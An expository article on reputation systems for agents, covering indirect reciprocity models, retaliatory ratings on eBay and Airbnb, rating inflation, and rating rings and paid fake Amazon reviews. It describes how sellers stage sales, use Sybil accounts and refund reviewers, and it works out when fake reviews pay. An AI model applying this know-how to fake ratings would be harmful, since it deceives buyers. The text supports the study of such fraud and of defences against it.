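# False ratings, rating rings and payments for honest feedback in reputation systems for agents

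## What is a reputation system, and why does it need honest reports?

A reputation system is a set of rules for collecting reports on past conduct, combining them and showing the result to those deciding whom to deal with. The star ratings beside a seller's name on a shopping site are a familiar example. Village talk about which roofer to avoid works in much the same way, with looser rules. The agents in such a system can be people, firms or computer programs. Economists, biologists and computer scientists study these systems largely because they allow cooperation between strangers who will probably never meet again.

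*Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) described online reputation systems when they were still new. The auction site eBay then had more than four million auctions running at a time and offered only limited insurance, yet most trades went well. After a sale, buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 and leave a short comment, and each user's running total appeared next to their name. Two people who trade every week behave well partly because they expect to trade again. Strangers don't have that expectation, but ratings give them a similar reason to behave well, because the next buyer reads what the last one wrote. When buyers can't tell good sellers from bad, they won't pay full price, so the good sellers leave and the market fills up with bad ones. The economist George Akerlof called this the "market for lemons".

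Resnick and colleagues name three requirements for a reputation system. Agents must stay around long enough to care about future dealings, someone must collect reports and pass them on, and people must use the reports when they decide whom to trust. The paper discusses honesty later, as a difficulty rather than a requirement, but a system that meets all three requirements can still fail because the reports are false.

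### From the event to the decision

Suppose a seller lists an LP as clean, but the buyer finds a scratch. The buyer is now a possible reporter, and the seller is the subject, the agent the report is about. A report is any statement about an agent's conduct, including the reporter's own: a star rating, a written review, a complaint to the site, a remark to a friend, or a seller's account of how the record left the shop. Gossip is a report about somebody else, made to third parties in free language rather than on a fixed rating form. In this case, the buyer posts a −1, the site adds it to the seller's total, and a stranger who sees the total next week buys elsewhere.

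False information can enter at every step, starting with the event itself if the seller claims that the record left the shop without a mark. McNally and Jackson (2013) used a simple game model in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* to show why cheats would do this. When agents help only those who behave well, a cheat who can misrepresent past acts keeps receiving help.

Then comes observation. Perhaps the buyer has a worn needle and the record is fine. An honest buyer now sends a wrong report.

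At the next step, the buyer can lie. A misreport is a report that deliberately differs from what the reporter observed. Misreports include undeserved praise, undeserved blame and a seller's false account of their own conduct. The report is compared with what the reporter observed, which may not be what happened. The buyer with the worn needle who complains in good faith therefore does not misreport, but a buyer who heard nothing wrong and complains anyway does, even if the record later turns out to have a scratch.

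The site then combines the reports. In 2000, eBay showed the number of good reports minus the number of bad ones, so a seller with 100 good reports and 20 bad ones had the same score as a seller with 80 good and none bad. Amazon showed an average. Neither figure shows how much the trades were worth or who made the reports. One party can therefore report under several false identities, which computer scientists call Sybils, and a seller with a bad reputation can sign up again under a new name. Resnick and colleagues reach the awkward conclusion that, because such name changes are possible, newcomers should be distrusted until they have earned trust by paying an entry fee or accepting worse prices.

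Kuwabara (2015), in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, stresses that a rating has no direct material effect on its subject and brings the victim no compensation. It affects the subject only through third parties who read the score and act on it. People do seem to act on such reports. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), in its review of experiments with human players, describes participants who based their choices on third-party reports even when these were noisy. It also describes an experiment by Fehr and Sutter in which an observer who could gossip raised both trust and trustworthiness, though a good part of the effect came from the observer's mere presence. A reputation system works because readers act on reports, but this also gives people a reason to send false ones.

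### The donation game

Theorists simplify this to a game with two moves. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a simple version in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, and also had language models play it. In each round, agents meet in random pairs, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can cooperate, which lowers its own payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b, where b is larger than c, or defect, which changes neither payoff. Agents switch roles every round, and no pair meets twice. A payoff one round later counts γ times as much as a payoff now, where γ, the discount factor, is at most 1.

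Everyone does better if everyone donates. But the recipient can never return the favor, so any benefit to the donor has to come from someone else who has heard about the donation. Helping someone because they helped others is called indirect reciprocity.

Whether it can last depends on whether the agents' strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that no single agent gains by changing its strategy alone. Zhu and colleagues use a stricter version, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which this must be true from every point the game could reach, so that no agent relies on empty threats.

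Suppose first that only the two partners see what the donor did. Donating lowers the donor's payoff by c and changes nothing later, because future partners don't know about it and the current partner never returns. Defecting is therefore better in every round, and universal defection is the only equilibrium. Even a complete public record doesn't help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to donate in that round, so nobody has a reason to donate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

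Now let the game go on without end, and let each recipient broadcast a message about the donor. Suppose the messages are true and donors help only those recipients whom nobody has ever reported for defecting. An agent who always donates pays c, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. Today that stream is worth

(γb − c) / (1 − γ²),

against zero for an agent who defects and never receives help again. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium if γ is at least c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1 the threshold is one third. At γ = 0.9 the cooperator's stream is worth about 8.9.

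Public gossip makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because universal defection is also an equilibrium. If all other donors ignore the messages, an agent gains nothing by earning good ones. Zhu and colleagues note that cooperation also collapses if recipients send false messages.

The recipient also has no positive reason to tell the truth. In the proof, others treat an agent according to what recipients have said about it, never according to what it has said about anyone else. Honesty is a best reply only because it ties with every lie, so even a slight favour or grudge can make lying the better choice. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, found the same tie on rating sites. If raters receive nothing for their reports, every way of reporting is an equilibrium, including honest reporting. They propose a payment that breaks the tie in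 favour of honesty.

False reports can undermine cooperation even when reporters have no favours to return or grudges to settle. Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, used an established model in which agents ask one another about third parties and adopt the answers. They started with 80 percent cooperators and 80 percent honest reporters and let both behaviours evolve. A reporter could be honest, call everyone good, call everyone bad, or always report the opposite of the truth. The simulations covered four rules for judging donors, with 1,700 runs for each. After 10,000 steps, cooperation had survived in 96 runs under the most successful rule and in none under the least successful. Starting from 90 percent instead of 80 raised the highest count only to 107.

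In these runs, agents neither gained nor lost by sending a report, whether honest or false, so the mix of honest and dishonest reporters drifted at random. Honest agents also passed on lies they believed. Once reputations became too inaccurate to distinguish cooperators from defectors, the defectors took over. The outcome is bleak because the model gives agents no way to check a report. Számadó and colleagues conclude that something outside the basic model has to keep reports honest for reputation to support cooperation.

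### What false reports cost

We can use a variation on the donation game to calculate how much false reporting cooperation can withstand. It is only an illustration, simpler than the published models, but its formula agrees with theirs.

We assume that only the latest report on an agent counts, and that refusing a badly reported partner doesn't harm a donor's reputation. Without the second assumption, a donor can lose its good reputation for turning away a known defector. In the strategy that Zhu and colleagues write down, this refusal still counts as defection, and the recipient truthfully reports it. Taken literally, the donor would do better to help the defector. Theorists usually avoid this problem with a principle called justified punishment, under which refusing a bad recipient leaves the donor's reputation intact. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary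 stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, count it among the principles behind the "leading eight", a well-known family of norms that sustain cooperation. They add that the evidence is mixed on whether people see such refusals as justified.

Now let recipients report a cooperator as bad with probability e and a defector as good with probability d. A donor who cooperates gets a good report with probability 1 − e, and a donor who defects gets one with probability d. So cooperating raises the chance of a good report by 1 − e − d. A good report brings b one round later, which is worth γb today. Cooperation pays when

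γb(1 − e − d) ≥ c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, a self-interested donor keeps giving only if e + d is at most about 0.63. If e is 0.1 and d is 0.5, a donation that costs 1 brings an expected return of 1.08, slightly more than it costs. If e rises to 0.2, the expected return falls to 0.81 and the donor stops giving. The limit is this high only because the benefit is three times the cost. With b = 1.5, it falls to about 0.26. If e + d is 1, a good report is equally likely whatever the donor did, so no benefit is large enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

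Glynatsi and colleagues show that, in general, cooperating is the best reply if the amount by which it raises the chance of a good reputation, multiplied by the long-run value of a good reputation, exceeds c. For simple norms, which ignore the donor's earlier standing, that value is b. Substituting e and d gives the formula above without γ, because their model does not discount the future. Számadó and colleagues use the special case in which both kinds of false report are equally likely.

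Glynatsi and colleagues also consider defectors who pass off a defection as help. If half of all defections are taken for cooperation and there are no other errors, b must be more than twice c under stern judging, one of the leading eight. All of this assumes that everyone shares the same opinion of each agent. *The Reciprocity Gradient* mentions work from 2018 in which the leading eight can become unstable when agents observe different things, so the real margin may well be narrower.

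False praise and false blame enter the formula in the same way but do different harm. While everyone cooperates, there are no defectors to praise, so false praise does harm only by making defection more tempting. False blame does harm immediately. With e = 0.2 and d = 0, the condition holds comfortably, but donors still turn away one recipient in five, even though every recipient has cooperated, and a fifth of the gains from cooperation are lost.

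### Lies, errors and silence

The formula is the same whether a false report comes from malice or from a faulty instrument, but the remedies differ. Számadó and colleagues distinguish incomplete observation, mistakes in passing on a signal, and deceit. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as more reports come in, and in the model Számadó and colleagues built on, enough rounds of talk among the agents repaired them. A dishonest reporter distorts the record repeatedly and systematically, so more reports from the same liar only make the false score look better supported.

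Silence can also mislead, even though an agent who says nothing has not misreported. Suppose that ten sales in a hundred go badly, that all ninety satisfied buyers post praise, and that only two of the other ten complain. Every report is true, yet 98 percent of them are positive when only 90 percent of the sales went well. Resnick and colleagues saw something similar on eBay, where users commonly negotiated before leaving a negative rating. As a result, only really bad conduct reached the record, and sellers who caused moderate discontent did not show up in it. Miller and colleagues cite a large sample of eBay trades from 1999 in which more than half drew feedback. That is a lot for unpaid work, but the missing reports could still skew the record.

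### Motives for misreporting

People's motives for not reporting honestly are mostly ordinary. Sellers may agree to rate one another well, and some raters are too nice to give a bad mark. A buyer who fears retaliation for a bad rating may post praise or keep quiet. Resnick and colleagues also describe blackmail that exploits this fear, in which one party threatens a bad report that has nothing to do with the other's conduct.

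Rivalry leads to false blame, because an agent who competes with the subject for customers or standing gains when the subject's reputation suffers. Számadó and colleagues cite studies of everyday life in which people often use gossip to damage rivals, and they object that the laboratory experiments that found gossip reliable gave players no reason to lie. Side payments, in cash or as a refund or discount, can buy either praise or blame. Miller and colleagues add that some reporters care mainly about their own image and give the opinion that will make them look good.

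A reporter may also want to save effort. Forming an opinion takes time and benefits only other people, so a reporter who has to file something may file "good" without having looked. This is a borderline case of misreporting, since the reporter observed nothing that the report could contradict. But the reporter is presenting a guess as an observation, and readers can't tell.

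## Why do trading partners give each other false ratings?

On many trading sites, buyers and sellers rate each other. If the site publishes each rating as soon as it arrives, whoever rates second can read the first rating and respond to it. A retaliatory rating is a bad rating given in response to a bad rating, regardless of the other trader's conduct. Traders can return praise in the same way. Rating in sequence therefore lets traders reward or punish each other's ratings, which can give them a reason to lie.

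### The buyer's choice

Suppose a buyer receives a lamp with a cracked base. The buyer values warning others at 1 but would lose 5 if the seller retaliated with a bad rating, perhaps because the buyer also sells on the site. If the seller retaliates with probability p, an honest complaint has an average payoff of 1 − 5p, while silence has a payoff of 0. The buyer therefore complains only if p is below 0.2. In general, the threshold is the value of the warning divided by the loss from retaliation.

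A buyer may gain even more from false praise than from silence. Suppose a good rating is worth 0.5 to the buyer, and the seller is 40 percentage points more likely to return one if the buyer has posted praise than if the buyer has stayed silent. False praise then gains the buyer 0.2 on average, so a buyer whose dislike of lying amounts to less than 0.2 will praise even a cracked lamp.

The buyer could also wait for the seller to rate first, since each side rates a trade only once and the seller could then no longer retaliate. But sellers can work this out too, and a seller who waits can still threaten a bad rating or promise a good one. A fixed deadline would let a buyer complain at the last minute, leaving the seller no time to respond. *Last Minute Feedback* (Klein, Lambertz and colleagues, 2005) examines eBay's rule for closing ratings with this fear of retaliation in mind.

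Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, suggest several reasons why a seller would carry out the threat, even though a bad rating for the buyer doesn't repair the seller's own record. Some sellers are angry. Others want future buyers to see the retaliation in their rating history and hesitate to complain. A seller may also hope to get the complaint withdrawn by offering to withdraw the bad rating in return.

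### Evidence from eBay

Bolton and colleagues analysed 700,000 eBay trades from seven countries, completed in 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers each left a rating in about 70 percent of trades. Both sides rated in 64 percent of trades, compared with the 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7) expected if they had decided independently. Sellers responded more strongly than buyers to the other side's rating. They rated 87.4 percent of the time when the buyer had already done so and 51.4 percent when the buyer had not. Buyers rated 74.1 percent of the time when the seller had already done so and 68.4 percent when the seller had not.

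The two sides' ratings also tended to agree. Resnick and Zeckhauser, in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, had found a high correlation between buyers' and sellers' ratings in data from 1999. But a trade that goes wrong can leave both sides dissatisfied, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one rating influenced the other. Bolton and colleagues therefore separated the trades by who rated first. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two sets of ratings put the trades in the same order and near 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. A shared bad experience should produce roughly the same agreement whoever rated first.

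Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. A seller who rates first may do so as soon as the money arrives, before the buyer has seen the goods, so the two ratings concern different things. But this doesn't explain why sellers who rated second agreed so closely with their buyers. Buyers on eBay paid before sellers shipped the goods, so by the time a buyer complained, the seller had long known whether the buyer had paid.

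The timing also points to retaliation. Sellers rated second in more than 70 percent of cases where both sides left praise, and in more than 85 percent where both ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn. Sellers took a median of 0.77 days to answer a negative rating with one of their own, compared with 2.98 days to give a negative rating to a buyer who had praised them.

Retaliatory ratings appeared in less than 1.2 percent of the trades in which both sides rated. But a threat of retaliation that works rarely has to be carried out, so the harm lies mostly in complaints that buyers never made. Among 742,829 eBay users with at least one rating, 67 percent had no negative ratings.

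Lian, Mackie-Mason and Resnick (2010), in *I Scratched Yours*, estimated how often eBay traders rated only if their partner had rated first. A rating posted after the partner's may be a response or may just be late, so they looked at when people rated partners who had left no rating, and used this to estimate how many of the later ratings would have arrived anyway. They found that buyers and sellers followed this "reciprocate only" strategy about 20 to 23 percent of the time. If many traders do this and few rate unprompted, a market can end up with very few ratings.

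Their estimate concerns whether people rate at all, and this kind of reciprocity can be useful. After a smooth trade, eBay sellers often told buyers they had left praise and would like some in return. The praise they got back was often true, and buyers might never have left it without the exchange. A rule that stops retaliation can therefore also reduce the number of honest ratings.

Dellarocas and Wood treated missing ratings as data to estimate how many unhappy buyers kept quiet. By their estimate, which Bolton and colleagues cite, buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21 percent of eBay trades. In a sample from eBay's American site, only 1.4 percent of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or withdrawn. The estimate depends on assumptions about people who left no rating, some of whom may have thought a small disappointment wasn't worth reporting, but the gap is still very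 large.

### Three rating rules in the laboratory

In a laboratory, unlike in trading data, researchers know the true quality of the goods. Bolton and colleagues had 192 students in Cologne trade for 60 rounds each. In every round, three buyers with private values between 100 and 300 bid for a seller's good. The winner's payment went through automatically, and the seller then chose a quality from 0 to 100 percent. Full quality cost the seller 100 and gave the buyer the good's full value, while half quality halved both the cost and the value.

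Suppose a buyer who valued the good at 200 won it for 150. If the seller delivered full quality, each side gained 50. With zero quality, the seller kept 150 and the buyer lost 150. Buyers had only the seller's past ratings to help them decide whether to trust the seller. Leaving a rating cost 1. The students took turns as buyer and seller, so a bad rating they received as a buyer would later count against them as a seller.

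Buyers couldn't withhold payment, so they had no way to cheat. Bolton and colleagues could therefore treat a bad rating from a seller as retaliation.

They compared three rules for rating. Under the open rule, a trader who hadn't yet rated could see the partner's rating and respond. Under the simultaneous rule, each side rated without knowing the other's rating. The third rule kept open ratings but added a form on which only the buyer scored quality, from 1 to 5. The seller didn't see that score before rating the buyer.

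| | Open | Simultaneous | Open plus one-sided form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who rated | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who rated | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Agreement between the two sides' ratings (tau) | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Lowest score at which trusting the seller paid | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Gains from trade, compared with the open rule | – | +16% (not significant) | +27% |

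Under every rule, buyers praised perfect quality and complained about very poor quality. But for quality from 40 to 99 percent, they gave lower ratings when the seller couldn't answer them or when they had the extra form, so a good score was more informative to the next buyer. "High quality" in the table means at least 90 percent, and a score is the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones.

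More accurate scores also helped trade. Under the open rule the students realised only 47 percent of the possible gains, mostly because sellers delivered poor quality or the buyer who valued the good most didn't win it. The one-sided form raised quality, prices and total gains. All three were also higher under the simultaneous rule, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Each rule had only eight independent groups of students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

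The one-sided form also had a finer scale, five points instead of three, which might have explained its success. Bolton and colleagues checked this by collapsing its scores to three points, and found that both the finer scale and the protection from retaliation made the scores more informative.

### eBay takes away the seller's bad rating

In spring 2007 eBay added a form of this kind. Buyers could score the seller on four points, such as the accuracy of the description and the speed of shipping, and the seller saw only averages. Because the ordinary public ratings continued, researchers could compare two reports by the same buyer on the same trade.

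About 15 percent of buyers who gave the lowest average score, 1 out of 5, still posted a positive public rating, as did 30 percent of those who gave a 2. At least some of these buyers were probably hiding a complaint, and they had good reason to. When a buyer gave the lowest score and a negative public rating, the seller retaliated 46.8 percent of the time. When the public rating was positive, the seller gave a negative one only 0.4 percent of the time. At a retaliation rate of 46.8 percent, the buyer of the cracked lamp would expect to lose 1.34 by complaining openly.

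Another eBay rule made retaliation more attractive. From 2004, a buyer and seller could agree to withdraw their ratings of each other, so that a seller who put things right could clear the record. But a seller could also post a bad rating just to bargain for the removal of the buyer's. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) quotes an advice column that recommended this.

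Their data on 573,567 eBay trades from June 2007 suggest that many sellers retaliated to get a buyer's negative rating withdrawn. Sellers who had answered a negative rating with one of their own then asked for withdrawal in 39 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for sellers who hadn't replied. But retaliation didn't seem to work, since sellers who retaliated were no more successful at getting the buyer's rating removed. Perhaps buyers who were already angry refused to give in, though sellers who retaliate may also be poor negotiators. About 16 percent of buyers' negative ratings had disappeared within four months, through mutual withdrawal or for other reasons, such as a claim that the buyer hadn't paid. Only 1.9 percent of buyers' ratings were negative to begin with, so these removals made warnings even rarer.

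Bolton and colleagues followed this up in laboratory markets. When both sides could cheat and both could rate, the option to withdraw ratings distorted reputations and reduced both trust and trustworthiness. Some buyers limited the damage by refusing to bargain away an honest complaint, even when refusing left them worse off. When only the seller could cheat and only the buyer could rate, most of the incentive to exploit the withdrawal rule disappeared.

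In 2008 eBay abolished the mutual withdrawal of ratings and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. It said it ended withdrawal because sellers should satisfy buyers from the start, and because sellers had been contacting buyers to get ratings changed. eBay soon brought back a limited version, which let sellers ask buyers for up to five rating revisions for every 1,000 ratings received.

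If sellers can't give buyers bad ratings, a buyer can threaten a seller with one without risking retaliation. Suppose a bad rating would cost a seller 20, and a buyer with a flawless lamp demands a refund of 10 in return for not posting one. If the seller thinks the buyer is more than 50% likely to carry out the threat, the seller expects to lose less by paying than by refusing. Sellers complained to eBay about this kind of blackmail, and about buyers who didn't pay or who invented faults, but Bolton and colleagues found little quantitative evidence beyond anecdotes.

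One-sided systems may also collect fewer ratings. On Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers rated, Bolton and colleagues estimated that about 36 to 41 percent of sales received a rating, roughly half the rate on eBay's sites. Still, a one-sided system suits a market where the buyer pays first and the seller has most of the opportunities to cheat. It suits home rentals less well, because a host who lets a stranger stay also takes a risk.

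### Hiding the first review on Airbnb

On Airbnb, a site for renting homes and rooms, guests and hosts have something to fear from each other, so it makes sense to keep both ratings. The site can still prevent retaliation through simultaneous reveal, which means hiding each review until both are in or the deadline has passed.

Some evidence for this rule existed before Airbnb tried it. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, adopted it in 2005. In the following 21 months, the correlation between the two sides' ratings averaged 0.21, down from 0.62 in the 15 months before. Average ratings hardly changed, and programmers received fewer ratings. On MercadoLivre in Brazil, which also hid ratings at first, 18.7 percent of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or withdrawn, many times the share on eBay's American and German sites. This comparison is weaker evidence, because trading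 habits and postal services also differ between countries.

*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) analyses an experiment that Airbnb began in May 2014. The site revealed guests' and hosts' reviews of each other simultaneously for one third of hosts, and showed each review immediately for another third. Reviewers in both groups had 14 days to write, and the analysis covers about 60,000 stays in each group.

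Simultaneous reveal made reviews slightly more critical. The share of guests' reviews that gave five stars fell from 74 to 73 percent, and the share with negative text rose from 13 to 14 percent. But one-star ratings from guests fell by 31 percent, according to *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020). Both changes would make sense if the rule let guests offer mild criticism without fearing a reply and also stopped them from taking revenge for a bad review they had just read.

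*Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews* (Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues, 2015), a preliminary draft with an earlier analysis of the same experiment, tested for revenge more directly. Airbnb also asked hosts, in confidence, whether they would recommend the guest, which gave a rough measure of how the stay had gone. Among guests who reviewed second and could read the host's review, a critical review raised the chance of a rating below five stars by about 70 percentage points, with the host's confidential answer held constant. When the host's review was hidden, the effect almost disappeared. With reviews hidden, hosts who reviewed first and wouldn't recommend the guest were also 12 percentage points more likely to criticise the guest in public.

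Simultaneous rating had made people rate less often in the laboratory, but on Airbnb the share of guests who wrote reviews rose from 67 to 69 percent, and the share of hosts rose from 72 to 79 percent. The likely reason is curiosity, since an Airbnb user who wanted to read the other side's review before the deadline had to write one first. Second reviews also arrived faster under the new rule, which fits this explanation. The students had no such reason to rate, because they learned the result at the end of the round whether or not they had rated.

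Airbnb extended simultaneous reveal to the whole site in July 2014. It is unclear whether users made better bookings as a result. In Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin writes that he and his co-authors found no effect on market outcomes, even with very large samples.

Many guests also stayed polite when nobody could retaliate. Under simultaneous reveal, guests who said in confidence that they wouldn't recommend a place still wrote nothing negative 33 percent of the time and gave it four or five stars 20 percent of the time. In Airbnb's surveys, guests who hadn't written a review often said that they didn't want to hurt the host's feelings or reputation. One explained, "I liked the host so felt bad telling him more of the issues."

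Fradkin and colleagues looked for this sympathy in the ratings by comparing reviews of the same listings before and after the host expanded to more than three properties. They assumed that guests have less personal contact with such hosts. After the expansion, guests who wouldn't recommend the listing were about 3 percentage points less likely to give it a high rating. The difference is small, and they didn't observe how much hosts and guests talked, but the result fits what guests said in the surveys. Hiding the first review can't remove this motive, because a guest who likes the host isn't worried about a reply.

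### Rating inflation

Politeness can also change what a rating means. Holtz and Fradkin describe Filippas, Horton and Golden's study of Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers. Ratings rose steadily from 2005 to 2014, when 80.7 percent were between 4.75 and 5 stars.

A freelancer loses future work after a bad rating, so clients feel bad about giving one and choose a slightly higher number. This raises the average, and a score that used to be respectable begins to look poor. Clients who don't want to hurt the freelancer must then go higher still, until almost everyone is near the top and ratings barely distinguish good work from excellent work.

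Improvement in the freelancers' work can't alone account for the steady rise in their public ratings. If it did, clients should also have become more positive in their private feedback, which had less effect on a freelancer's prospects, but private feedback did not show the same steady rise.

It is debatable whether an inflated rating is still a misreport. If clients use five stars to mean "no serious problems", a client who gives five stars for adequate work misleads nobody who knows the custom. A newcomer who doesn't know it may take 4.6 for a high score when it is one of the lowest on the site.

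Holtz and Fradkin suggest showing how a freelancer's rating compares with others on the site, changing the wording of the form, or relying more on private feedback. But clients are frank in private feedback because it does the freelancer little harm, so they may begin to inflate it too if the site starts using it to decide who gets work.

### Silence as information

Another approach is to count the customers who didn't leave a rating. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels report in *Engineering cooperation* that Nosko and Tadelis found eBay sellers had a mean of 99.3 percent positive ratings and a median of 100 percent. A buyer can learn very little from such figures. Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing the number of positive ratings by the number of sales instead of the number of ratings, and called the result the effective percent positive.

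Two sellers might have 100 sales each, the first with 70 positive ratings and one negative, and the second with 50 positive ratings and none negative. The second seller does better on the usual measure, the percentage of ratings that are positive, with 100 percent against 98.6. The first does better on the effective measure, the percentage of sales that received a positive rating, with 70 percent against 50. In a study of eBay, buyers got better matches when the site's search results took the effective measure into account.

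The measure assumes that silent customers are, on average, less happy than those who speak. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) describes a second experiment, in which Airbnb tested this assumption. The site looked at guests who had stayed in places without any reviews and had not written one after several days. It offered half of them a $25 coupon for a review, whatever the review said. According to the paper, the offer raised the number of reviews by 70 percent and lowered the share with five stars by eight percentage points, so the guests who would otherwise have stayed silent had indeed been less satisfied.

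Missing reviews also seem to have distorted Airbnb's ratings more than fear of retaliation did. The 2015 draft estimates that if every guest had reviewed these new listings, the share of five-star ratings would have been about 6 percentage points lower. Simultaneous reveal lowered it by only about 1 point. Guests rarely had bad stays, and about 97 percent of reviewers said privately that they would recommend the place. But when a stay went badly, the public text didn't mention it 56 percent of the time, mostly because the guest hadn't written anything.

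A missing rating is still weak evidence about any particular sale. Some buyers are too busy to leave one, and a seller who reminds every customer will have fewer missing ratings than an equally good seller who doesn't. The reviews that Airbnb bought with coupons were critical in tone, but Fradkin reports that they were less closely related to the quality of the listing than ordinary reviews were, and that guests' matches with listings got slightly worse.

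## How do rating rings and paid reviews work?

Airbnb's coupons for reviews didn't depend on the rating. Other payments reward only praise, and some sellers agree to praise one another without payment. In both cases, the ratings reflect the deal, so the next buyer can't use them to judge the seller's conduct.

In a rating ring, agents agree in advance to praise one another or to give outsiders bad ratings. Unlike traders who return each other's praise after a sale, ring members may never have traded. If the site accepts ratings only after a sale, they can fake one, in which one member pays another, receives an empty box and gets the money back outside the site. A seller without a ring can pay real customers instead, usually by refunding the price once a five-star review appears. The same methods can produce one-star reviews of a rival.

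### The arithmetic of a ring

If ten accounts all rate one another, each gives and receives nine ratings, and the ring creates 90 in total. A ring of n accounts creates n(n − 1) ratings. A ring of 100 accounts therefore creates 9,900, which is 110 times as many as a ring of ten.

Staging sales makes a rating ring more expensive, but often not by much. If ten members each "sell" a $5 item to the other nine and the site takes 8 percent of each sale, every rating costs the ring 40 cents and all 90 cost $36. A member who then cheats a real buyer and gets a bad rating still has 90 percent positive ratings. The ring can also lower a rival's score. If each of the ten accounts leaves one bad rating, a rival with 40 good ratings drops from 100 to 80 percent positive.

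Ten people in a ring have to rely on one another to give the ratings they agreed on, although this is easy to check when ratings are public. One person running ten accounts, known as Sybils, doesn't have to rely on anyone else, so Sybils are a natural way to build a ring.

### Five stars for a refund

People who trade in fake reviews try to hide it, so most researchers have had to infer which reviews are fake. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio observed the trade directly by sending research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. Between March and October 2020 they found about 23 such groups on an average day. Each had about 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day, though many people and posts probably appeared in several groups.

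A seller would post a photo of the product and settle the terms with a reviewer by private message. To avoid detection by Amazon, the seller didn't send a link. The reviewer searched for the product by keyword and bought it at full price, so Amazon labelled the review a "Verified Purchase". Sellers typically asked reviewers to wait ten days before posting and encouraged long reviews with photos. After the five-star review appeared, the seller refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15 percent of products, the seller added a commission averaging $6.24. Often the reviewer hadn't used the product or even opened it.

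He and colleagues followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. The products were generally established and well rated. When the researchers first saw them in the groups, they had a median of 45 reviews and an average rating of 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products. Only 94 were in their first month on Amazon. Earlier campaigns that the researchers didn't see may have raised some of these ratings.

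After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. The higher ratings faded within two to four weeks. Weekly sales rose from about 16 units to about 20, but many sellers also cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so not all of the increase can be attributed to the reviews.

To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a sudden purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the purge lost most of the reviews they had paid for. They otherwise behaved much like sellers who recruited at other times, so their products could serve as a comparison group. In a shorter paper, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, the same researchers estimate that fake reviews improved a product's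 sales rank by about 16 percent. The estimate assumes that Amazon did not single out products that were already going to sell badly, and the researchers report that the two groups' sales had followed similar trends beforehand.

Fake reviews could, in theory, do buyers little harm. If good sellers gain the most from extra stars, perhaps because their customers come back, they may buy the most fake reviews. High ratings would then still point to good products, and the payments would work rather like advertising. This outcome is an equilibrium in a 2006 model by Dellarocas, which He and colleagues cite.

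The Amazon data mostly suggest the opposite. After recruiting stopped, average ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks, sales declined and the share of one-star reviews rose substantially. That share also rose for young products, whose sellers had the best excuse for buying a first few reviews. Some of these one-star reviews may come from buyers who expected too much of an ordinary product, but they had still paid for something worse than the ratings led them to expect.

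### When does a fake review pay?

He and colleagues also calculate what a fake review costs a seller. For a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, the seller receives the $25 less Amazon's 8 percent commission, then refunds the price, the sales tax and the PayPal fee. The review costs the seller about $19.40, made up of the $15 production cost and about $4.40 in tax and fees. An ordinary sale earns $8 after production cost and commission, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, an ordinary sale earns only $3, and the review has to bring in 8.1 extra sales.

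At a given price, sellers need fewer extra sales to make fake reviews worthwhile when a product is cheaper to make. Such products are probably worse, so this is bad for buyers.

The calculation leaves out the risk of punishment, which is simple to add. Let Q be the number of extra sales a review brings, m the profit on each, C the cost of the review including rebate and fees, p the probability of punishment and L the loss if it happens. Buying the review pays when

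Qm > C + pL.

If each fake review carries a 1 percent risk of a ban that would cost the seller $2,000, the expected penalty is $20. The seller whose product costs $15 to make now needs 4.9 extra sales instead of 2.4.

A milder penalty is to delete the review, but this has to happen quickly. Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews on the products in the study, and it seems to have chosen them well. On average, though, it deleted them more than 100 days after they appeared, when sellers had already had their boost in sales.

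The law can raise both p and L. The practice is unlawful according to He and colleagues, who cite a February 2019 case in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused a maker of weight-loss supplements of buying fake reviews on Amazon. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into misleading online reviews in May 2020. In 2024 the FTC adopted a rule against buying and selling fake reviews, with civil penalties for businesses that knowingly break it. Enforcement across borders is probably harder. American trademark records allowed He and colleagues to trace the sellers of about 70 percent of the products, and 84 percent of those products came from sellers in China.

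### Attacks on rivals

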